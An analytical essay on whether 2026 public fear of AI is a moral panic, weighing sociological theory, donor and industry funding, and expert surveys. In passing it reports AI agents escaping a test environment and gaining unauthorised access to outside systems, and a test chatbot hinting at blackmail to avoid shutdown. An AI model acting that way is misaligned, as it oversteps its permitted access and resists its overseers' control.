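Downs also said that problems that go through the cycle share three traits: most people suffer little from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI fits the second trait. It fits the first only partly, because extinction risk has hurt nobody so far but higher electricity prices can reach every household on a grid. It fits the third poorly, because AI companies and their products keep making news.

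The psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) presents the version of this argument closest to AI. It begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Parents today would be glad if their children listened to radio plays. Orben describes a four-stage cycle. The public becomes worried about a new technology. Politicians use the worry for their own gain and leave scientists to find answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Their results come too late to guide policy, and by then a newer technology has started the cycle again.

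One cause, in Orben's view, is technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. In a 1998 study she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. Much talk about AI, both hopeful and fearful, rests on the same belief. But the panics Orben studied were mostly about children's leisure. The adults who raised the alarm seldom thought they were in danger themselves, whereas people who warn of extinction from AI believe they are.

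### The writers who call it a panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) attacks a documentary for false balance, which she says gives "disproportionate weight to baseless claims". The film puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that advanced AI will kill everyone. Weiss-Blatt introduces him as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. False balance would be a serious failure of journalism if the evidence were as one-sided as she believes, but Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, also sees a significant risk of extinction. Her complaint would be harder to make about a film that put Li beside him.

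*The AI technopanic and its effects* traces the alarm back to 2022, when Blake Lemoine suggested that Google's chatbot LaMDA might be sentient and compared it to a bright eight-year-old. The story was still recent when ChatGPT came out that November. If this account is right, many people were already wondering whether chatbots could be alive when they first used a capable one.

James Lewis makes the historical argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964, for example, the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s people thought the planet could not sustain four billion inhabitants, and it now has eight billion. Lewis blames the fear of AI on films made under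 the threat of nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government, and competition for attention in which frightening stories draw the biggest audiences. Townhall's *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026) also cites the "population bomb" as a precedent, and accuses Democrats of adopting AI as a new crisis to blame on President Trump before the midterms.

In *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, the columnist Josh Hammer (2026) applies the sociologists' term to the alarm about AI, which he calls "baseless" and likens to the Salem witch trials and the Covid lockdowns. He is amazed that AI executives are encouraging a panic about their own product. He does accept some worries, such as chatbots telling a troubled girl how to harm herself. His evidence for a sudden change in opinion is weak because he compares the Politico poll on whether AI will destroy humanity with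 a December 2025 poll that found Americans evenly split on data centres, a different kind of AI risk.

Other critics apply the charge only to extinction risk. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI already causes real harm and that "end-of-the-world fantasies" have made matters worse. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball refers to "the current panic" but takes other risks seriously, including lost jobs, disinformation and the power of AI companies. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), by contrast, applies the term to fears about employment and education. People who agree that there is an AI panic may therefore disagree about almost every specific fear.

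### The five criteria applied to AI

Concern about data centres, jobs and deepfakes is clearly high. It is less clear that concern about extinction was unusually high, since YouGov found almost the same level in spring 2026 as three years earlier, and few voters named AI as a top issue. Weiss-Blatt herself used the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", which is listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page. If the headline was right, any panic about extinction at that time was limited to journalists, politicians and people in the field. Concern rose later in 2026, mainly among liberals.

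A moral panic directs hostility at a folk devil, and fear of AI fits this part of the definition poorly. The obvious candidates are AI companies and the firms that build data centres. Folk devils in the classic cases were outsiders with little power to answer back, such as teenagers on scooters. AI companies are among the richest businesses in the world, and they have lobbyists, sympathetic politicians and political action committees. Garland argues that when the accused can defend themselves, the result is less a moral panic than a culture war between rival groups. In the culture war over AI, the people who give warnings also get abuse. Jacob Coxon's resignation from his research job at Anthropic made news that September. After he went public, Marcus saw false claims about how long Coxon had worked there and an unsupported story that he was a Democratic operative.

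Data centres came closest to meeting the test of consensus. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict building. Extinction risk brought together some unlikely allies. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called it "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at the same event. But the President dismissed the warnings, and Democrats were much more worried than Republicans. In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a classic study of a panic about mugging, Stuart Hall and his colleagues looked for experts who appeared to talk "with one voice". AI experts, including Hinton and Marcus, disagreed publicly about extinction.

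Volatility also varies with the kind of AI risk. Opinion turned suddenly against data centres, and Lichtenberg reports that three separate trackers date the turn to February and March 2026. But general concern about AI stayed near its 2023 level for three years in Pew's surveys, and a panic should have subsided by then. The surge of September 2026 is too recent to judge.

It is doubtful that the fear of extinction is a *moral* panic at all. Garland separates moral panics, in which people disapprove of a threat to their values, from reactions to material hazards such as nuclear accidents or global warming, in which they fear physical harm and are unsure how likely it is. He warns against drawing the line too sharply, because people who start by fearing a hazard often end up condemning a way of life. A reference article from EBSCO draws a firmer line and excludes the reaction to the attacks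 of September 11, 2001, because the attacks threatened no specific social value. By that standard, fear that AI will kill people is a different kind of social anxiety, whether or not it is excessive. Fear that AI will make students stop thinking for themselves fits Cohen's idea of a moral panic much better.

### Disproportion depends on the size of the risk

The remaining criterion, disproportion, is what makes "panic" a criticism. To say that a reaction is too big, one has to know how big the danger is. Suppose AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing all eight billion people within ten years. The expected number of deaths is then 800 million, and a country in which 6% of voters call AI a top issue is not taking the danger nearly seriously enough. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected number is 800, and the same public attention looks excessive. Because the polls, headlines and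 speeches in Congress are the same in both cases, only an estimate of the risk can show whether the reaction is disproportionate, and anyone who has such an estimate can argue from it directly, without the word "panic".

Some sceptics skip this step. Lewis writes of those who warn of extinction, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not", and then explains why they say it. His explanations may be good, but they would account equally well for a true warning, since a true story about the end of the world also sells. José Picardo, a consultant to schools, is more careful. In *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (2026), he compares the worry about AI in schools with Cohen's model and concedes that "we don't yet know the true size of the harm".

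Sociologists have argued for decades about the criterion of disproportionality. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici*, concludes that science cannot determine what a proportionate reaction would be. Goode, in *moral panics and disproportionality*, defends the criterion using the alarm over LSD in the 1960s. Garland argues that researchers can measure conduct, damage and even the size of some risks, but that people will always disagree about how much moral outrage a given harm deserves. On his view, the charge of panic is easiest to test for local harms from AI. Analysts can work out how much of an electricity bill is due to data centres and compare it with what residents believe. They have no comparable data for extinction, which would happen only once.

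Sociologists can be reluctant to call a reaction a moral panic when they do not know the size of the threat, as some were after the attacks of September 2001. Six months after the attacks, a journalist asked several specialists in moral panics, including Goode, whether America was having one. They said that the reaction matched the model in most respects, but all refused to use the term. Garland thinks they were mainly unwilling to express scepticism in front of so many grieving people, but partly they could not tell how likely another attack was. Some years later, books and articles began to call the reaction a panic.

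#### What past alarms can show

The sceptics' best reply is that if most fears of new technology come to nothing, the next one deserves a low starting probability. That reasoning is sound, but the result depends on which past fears are counted as false alarms. Lewis includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. By Lewis's own figure, Covid killed seven million. The prediction was too high, but a warning of a deadly pandemic made in 2019 is a poor example of a false alarm. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war threatened human existence, so his own history includes at least one technology that deserved the fear.

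In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a group that studies digital policy, noted that "humans are still around" three years after an open letter called for a pause in AI development. That is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even if the chance of extinction were 10% over a decade, spread evenly, humanity would have had a 97% chance of surviving the first three years.

Observers cannot always tell a false alarm from a true one by how people behave. Garland describes two alarms about child abuse. In the early 1990s, many people in Britain believed that satanic cults were ritually abusing children. The claims appear to have had no basis, yet people went to prison because of them. A few years later, people feared that child pornography was spreading on the internet. Philip Jenkins, a self-described libertarian who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk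 this fear but found that the material was a "substantial presence" online and worse than most people could imagine. Both alarms involved intense concern, hatred of the supposed culprits and wide agreement that something terrible was happening.

Jenkins could examine material that already existed. Extinction is a forecast, so nobody can check it in the same way, although researchers can check some of the claims behind it, such as whether AI systems evade restrictions that people place on them. It also matters whether people stand by their warnings as they learn more. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* recalls "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in 1986, and by 2004 he wished he had never coined the term. Hinton, by contrast, had thought that human-level AI was decades away, then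 decided that it might come sooner and left Google in 2023 to talk about the danger. Experts can change their minds for bad reasons, but a list of failed alarms should show which ones their originators had abandoned.

Cohen later wrote about the opposite failing, denial, in which people refuse to acknowledge something terrible. They may say that nothing happened, that it was not what it looked like, or that it was justified. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, accuses the sceptics of denial. This accusation has the same weakness as the charge of panic, because people can be in denial only about a real danger. Garland points out that sociologists have names for reacting too much and too little, but none for reacting about right.

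### How a belief can cascade

Moral panic theory describes an alarm from the outside, while the theory of availability cascades explains how sensible people can come to share it. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines this shortcut with two social processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. In a reputational cascade, people repeat what others say to win approval or avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. The result is an availability cascade, in which each person who repeats a claim makes it more familiar and so seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it.

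Activists, officials and companies can all try to start an availability cascade, and Kuran and Sunstein call those who do availability entrepreneurs. Their main examples are scares they consider overblown, including the one over Alar, a chemical used on apples. But they also credit such campaigns with drawing attention to neglected problems, and they count the struggle for black civil rights as a cascade.

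#### A worked example

A numerical example can illustrate the informational part. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people take turns announcing which they think it is. Each person has one private piece of evidence, a signal, that is right two times in three. Each also hears the earlier announcements, but not the signals behind them.

The first two people each follow their own signal. If the second person's signal contradicts the first person's announcement, the evidence is evenly balanced, and the example assumes that he then trusts his own signal. Both announcements therefore reveal the speakers' signals.

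Now suppose both say "true" and the third person's signal points to "false". A signal that is right two times in three doubles the odds of the answer it points to. Two signals for "true" make the odds 4 to 1, and one against brings them down to 2 to 1. "True" is still more likely, so the third person rationally ignores her own signal and says "true". The fourth person knows she would have said "true" whatever her signal, so he learns nothing from her answer. He starts from the same odds of 4 to 1 and also says "true" whatever his own signal, as does everyone after him. If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

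| Signals of the first two people | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone settles on the right answer |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone settles on the wrong answer |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The process starts afresh |

A cascade is four times as likely to settle on the right answer as on the wrong one, and this ratio stays the same each time the process starts over, so the crowd ends up wrong one time in five. There is a 91% chance that a cascade has begun by the time six people have spoken. If people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, instead of trusting their own signal, the crowd is wrong two times in seven.

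Everyone in the example is calm and sensible, but once two people agree, the rest of the crowd adds no information, so agreement among a million people may reflect the evidence of only two. If 101 such people voted by secret ballot instead, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, because the arithmetic is the same either way. Lichtenberg makes this point about Coxon's post, whose huge audience was neither evidence that he was more credible than those who had said the same before him nor evidence against him. Reassurance can spread in the same way. If the first two people to speak had said that AI was safe, the third would have had equally good reason to agree.

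People with much better evidence can resist a cascade. A signal that is right nine times in ten gives odds of 9 to 1, which outweigh the crowd's 4 to 1. AI researchers might have such evidence, but Kuran and Sunstein note that cascades can also take hold within a small group that shares a cause. A thousand researchers who fear extinction add little to what a few early writers knew if most of them took the belief from those writers, but they add a great deal if they reached it separately, through their own work on AI systems.

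## The case that organised campaigns built the concern

Critics who have traced the funding behind AI warnings disagree about who is responsible. Some blame wealthy donors in effective altruism, a movement that directs giving by its estimated impact and came to treat AI as a threat to human survival. Others blame AI companies, arguing that executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, distract from harm that AI already does, or get rules that suit them. Both groups can point to real payments, but they also have to show that the payments changed what people believe.

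### Donors in effective altruism

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex", Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the *AI Panic* newsletter. She has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and she traces much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. By her count, these donors have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave by far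 the most.

That total includes research, so it isn't all publicity spending. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has funded technical work at OpenAI and Anthropic. But research can shape opinion too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. Their grants helped supply staff to AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Journalists quote such people and legislators ask them for advice, so the donors could have influenced the public without advertising.

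In October 2026, The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published an investigation that tied this network to the events of that summer. On July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. On August 26, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the agents' escape. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two weeks later, and on September 12 Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown.

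The Review calls this a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists. For almost every step, it documents ties between the people involved and the movement: accounts on an online forum, previous jobs, grants, a marriage and some former romantic partners. Coefficient Giving appears repeatedly, as the majority funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, the largest donor to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and one of the largest donors to Redwood.

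There is good evidence of planning only for Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced it from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. He and the newspaper must have arranged this in advance, and a communications firm reportedly worked with him too. This does not show that anyone planned the whole summer's events. The Review calls the Hugging Face incident "standalone" and does not suggest that effective altruists made OpenAI's agents break out. Campaigners can have proposals ready before an incident without having caused it, as fire safety campaigners do before a fire.

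The personal ties are weaker evidence of coordination than their number suggests. Until recently, few people worked on catastrophic risk from AI, and many of them knew one another, read the same forum and applied to the same foundations. An investigator would find such ties whether or not anyone had coordinated the events of 2026. Messages or meeting notes that set out a plan would be much stronger evidence, but the Review published none. It grants that a slowdown might reduce existential risk, and ends by questioning the network's "ultimate motives" without saying what they are.

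#### When donors fund people who already agree

The dates in the Review make it unlikely that grants created the researchers' beliefs. Beth Barnes joined the Effective Altruism Forum in 2014 and started a student society for the movement the next year, but she didn't found METR until 2022. Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood, also joined the forum in 2014. Donors appear to have chosen people who already shared their outlook, as donors to churches and political parties usually do.

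Such funding can mislead the public even if every recipient is sincere. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think extinction is a serious risk, and one in ten on each side speaks in public. People then hear 10 worried researchers and 90 unworried ones. If donors pay another 40 of the worried researchers to write reports and give interviews, the worried share of the researchers people hear rises from 10% to 36%, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of all 1,000 would still show 10%, so it is a better guide to expert opinion than a count of reports or television appearances.

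Grants may also make it harder for people to change their minds. A researcher paid by donors who fear extinction has a reason not to conclude that the risk is small, just as an AI company employee with valuable shares has a reason not to conclude that it is large. These incentives don't show which of them is right. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

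#### Whether the donors' fears became the public's

People's main fears about AI differ from the donors', which is evidence against the idea that donors built public concern. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation would presumably have preferred the opposite result. Opposition rose fastest in 2026 over data centres, which are not a traditional concern of effective altruists either.

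General concern in Pew's surveys jumped soon after the release of ChatGPT and has changed little since. A decade of grants does not easily explain a jump within a few months. The donors may have had more effect on how people interpreted ChatGPT, because the organisations they funded could supply journalists with experts and terms for describing the danger.

Sacks cited as evidence that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including state control of the Chinese press. Comparing the United States with other democracies is a fairer test, and the results are mixed. Americans stand out for their general concern about AI but hardly for their fear of extinction.

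### Sponsored videos

Some safety groups now pay to reach the public directly. One of them, the British nonprofit ControlAI, says in *Superintelligent AI* that it wants governments to prohibit the development of AI far more capable than humans. When The Philadelphia Inquirer looked, the 2025 and 2026 videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

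The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 projects since it started a programme for online media in 2025. It says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on the programme. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society. Those effects could include extinction, but one fellow posts mainly about work and jobs.

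ControlAI bought a much larger audience than it could attract alone, but even if each of those 3.4 million views had come from a different American adult, the two videos would have reached little more than 1% of them. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls also barely changed between June 2025 and spring 2026. Hank Green, the presenter who made the SciShow deal, was not converted either. He said that he takes the various views seriously but leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

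The largest audience in the Inquirer's account came more from a video's title than from sponsorship. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot hinted that it might blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. Critics can fairly call the new title sensationalism, but its success also suggests that there was already a large audience for frightening stories about AI.

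### Extinction as a company strategy

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, thinks the companies gain most from such stories. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to call for more research, and other industries later copied them. He argues that AI executives defend themselves differently, by talking about a future catastrophe instead of disputing evidence of present harm.

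In his account, this makes discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes look minor, and it lets companies claim that only they can control what they have built. Others add that it is good advertising, because describing a system as powerful enough to end civilisation makes it seem worth buying.

Kayser-Bril supports the argument with a sequence of events. Official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. That May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on extinction risk. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the statement's words and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in America. A few months later, she pushed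 to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and officials could have become more worried because AI had become more capable. The failure to pause is also ambiguous, because an executive who sincerely feared the technology might still refuse to stop alone, since competitors would carry on and the danger would remain. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

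He points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, which makes the AI companies' behaviour unusual. The contrast also raises a doubt about the theory, because frightening the public is normally bad for business, which is presumably why nuclear companies avoided it.

If the aim was to distract the public, it has failed, since far more people are very concerned about deepfakes, privacy and jobs than about extinction. Legislators may be easier to distract. Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

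#### Anthropic and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its regulators, or over the rules themselves, to turn them to its own advantage. Anthropic is the company critics most often accuse of seeking it, and it has paid openly to draw attention to AI risk. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, an American nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and is separate from the polling firm Public First. Announcing the gift in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) cited the misuse of AI and the possibility of systems acting outside their users' control. It gave another $20 million in July, describing the donation as one way "to raise the salience of this urgent policy debate".

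Anthropic itself says it wants people to think more about AI risk. It also has a commercial interest in some of the rules it supports. It wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China and action against distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers. Both measures would protect Anthropic's lead. Safety testing and outside evaluation also cost small companies proportionally more than large ones.

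Other parts of the programme would hurt Anthropic. Anthropic wants governments to be able to fine companies and to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. The proposed testing requirements target frontier developers, the few companies with the most capable models, a group that includes Anthropic but not most start-ups. A company interested only in shutting out small competitors would have proposed rules that burdened it less.

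Anthropic also links the charges against donors to those against companies, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised that company's safety practices, told the Inquirer that safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many advocates were too close to the companies to propose measures that would really hurt those companies.

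#### What companies let their staff say

OpenAI's record suggests that it did not welcome alarm spread by its employees, though a company that profited from alarm should. In 2024, news reports revealed that it had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

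This is evidence against the idea that companies welcome any frightening story about AI, but weaker evidence against the subtler idea that executives want to control the story. A chief executive may like to speak about the dangers of superintelligence in general and still not want an engineer to describe a failed safety test. Many companies outside AI also stop former staff from criticising them, whatever the subject. And the restraint on staff was clearly not complete by July 2026, when 1,300 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

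### Where the industry's political money went

What AI companies and their investors fund is the best evidence of what they want. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI development and wants a national standard that would override stricter state laws. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must report them.) Public First Action was set up to counter Leading the Future and defends the states' right to regulate, as The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* explains.

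Koltai (2026) writes in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future's network received $125 million, but election filings support a lower figure. NOTUS reports that the super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on filings, puts the super PAC's total at $75.1 million. The larger figure probably comes from an announcement that the group and its affiliates had $125 million "in commitments", a phrase used in Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026).

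| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm | Leading the Future | $50 million | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | September 2025 |
| Leading the Future | Build American AI, its advocacy arm | $5 million | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | February and July 2026 |
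| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PACs | $1 million | May 2026 |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First's super PACs | $2.15 million | June 2026 |

Citation Needed's *Public First* reports the employees' gifts. Anthropic's own $40 million cannot be used to influence candidates' elections, although a gift for public education may free other donors' money for campaigning. Both Citation Needed and the Stanford Review describe Anthropic as the network's main funder, which may overstate its share. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, a quarter of the total the group claimed. Even with the July gift, its share would be no more than about 40%. The nonprofit does not have to name its other donors, so outsiders cannot check who they are.

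By the end of the midterms, Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Little of this money could have taught voters to fear or like AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future paid for ads that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting MAGA, President Trump's movement, and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

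*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from election records that the networks spent $21.3 million on one primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's law requiring leading AI companies to publish their safety protocols, lost after Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in ten days that June and credited a backlash against such spending.

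#### Why companies fund opposition to AI rules

Federal rules could reduce profits by delaying new models or forcing companies to change how their products work. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes delays especially costly. The Brockmans donated as individuals and later backed out of a promised second $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested.

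People who see extinction talk as a strategy answer that executives may want the prestige of building something dangerous without the laws that usually come with it. Greg Brockman signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement while his donation helped to elect opponents of binding restrictions, which is the combination Kayser-Bril describes. The theory can explain why a company that resists binding rules would issue warnings, but not why Anthropic supports such rules.

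It also doesn't fit how the rest of the industry treats people who give warnings. The super PACs supported by OpenAI's backers, Meta and allies of the President call them "doomers" and accuse them of holding America back. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed their rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the industry had thought fear of its products was good advertising, it would hardly have spent so much fighting the people who spread it. By late October, the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

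### Influencers paid to warn about China

Build American AI paid people to spread fear of Chinese AI rather than of AI in general. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises an investigation by the magazine Wired. In the first phase of the campaign, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. In the second, marketing agencies offered some of them thousands of dollars per video to say that China's progress threatened Americans' jobs, data and national security. The suggested scripts had them make these points while cooking or looking after children. Some posts carried an advertising label, but viewers could not always tell who had paid. Several creators turned the offer down.

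Other paid posts linked to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote them. Philip Dowdell, who wrote it for the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, noticed that their links all passed through the same tracking address, which he connected to a marketing firm called Urban Legend. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", others defended selling American chips to China, and only three took a cautious view of AI.

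Most of the posts were not labelled as advertisements, and the links do not show who paid Urban Legend. One post named Build American AI, so that group may have funded part of the campaign, but Dowdell could not establish that it funded the rest. Urban Legend declined to comment.

A viewer who believed Build American AI's message would worry about AI and want the United States to build it faster. In a survey, that person might say they were very concerned about AI's effect on jobs or privacy, and the pollster would count them with people who want development to stop.

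## The case that people are responding to real events and sincere experts

The simplest explanation for the concern is that people have good reasons for it. The argument has three steps. AI experts warned for decades that capable machines might pursue the wrong goals and escape human control. In July 2026, AI agents did something similar to what the experts had warned about. People heard about it, or heard the experts, and became more worried. The evidence is good for the first step and fairly good for the second. The third is the hardest to establish because much of the worry began before the events.

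### Warnings before the news coverage

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published an early version of the warning in the journal *Science* in 1960. He argued that machines may act too fast for people to step in, so whoever starts one had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought such a machine would probably exist before 2000, which turned out to be wrong.

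In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A machine much cleverer than humans could therefore be disastrous for them even without ill will.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Respondents put the chance that machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. Two of the groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, so they probably took this risk more seriously than most computer scientists did.

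The best-known warning came in May 2023, weeks after Geoffrey Hinton left Google. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Time reported that hundreds of AI scientists and other experts signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. ChatGPT had been in the news for six months by then, so the older texts are better evidence that experts did not get their concern from news coverage.

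### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports on the third survey, from October 2023. The group invited people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of about 15%.

Respondents each answered one of several questions about extinction. Some estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Others estimated the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. This median should not be higher than the first, since loss of control is only one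 of the ways AI could cause that outcome, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome.

The fourth survey appeared in September 2026, in the middle of the public alarm, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, so neither the events of July 2026 nor Jacob Coxon's resignation could have influenced them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. On the general extinction question, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Researchers also expected faster progress than in 2016, when the middle estimate for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. By the end of 2024 it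 was 2042. That date also depends on the wording, since researchers asked when all occupations could be automated gave 2098.

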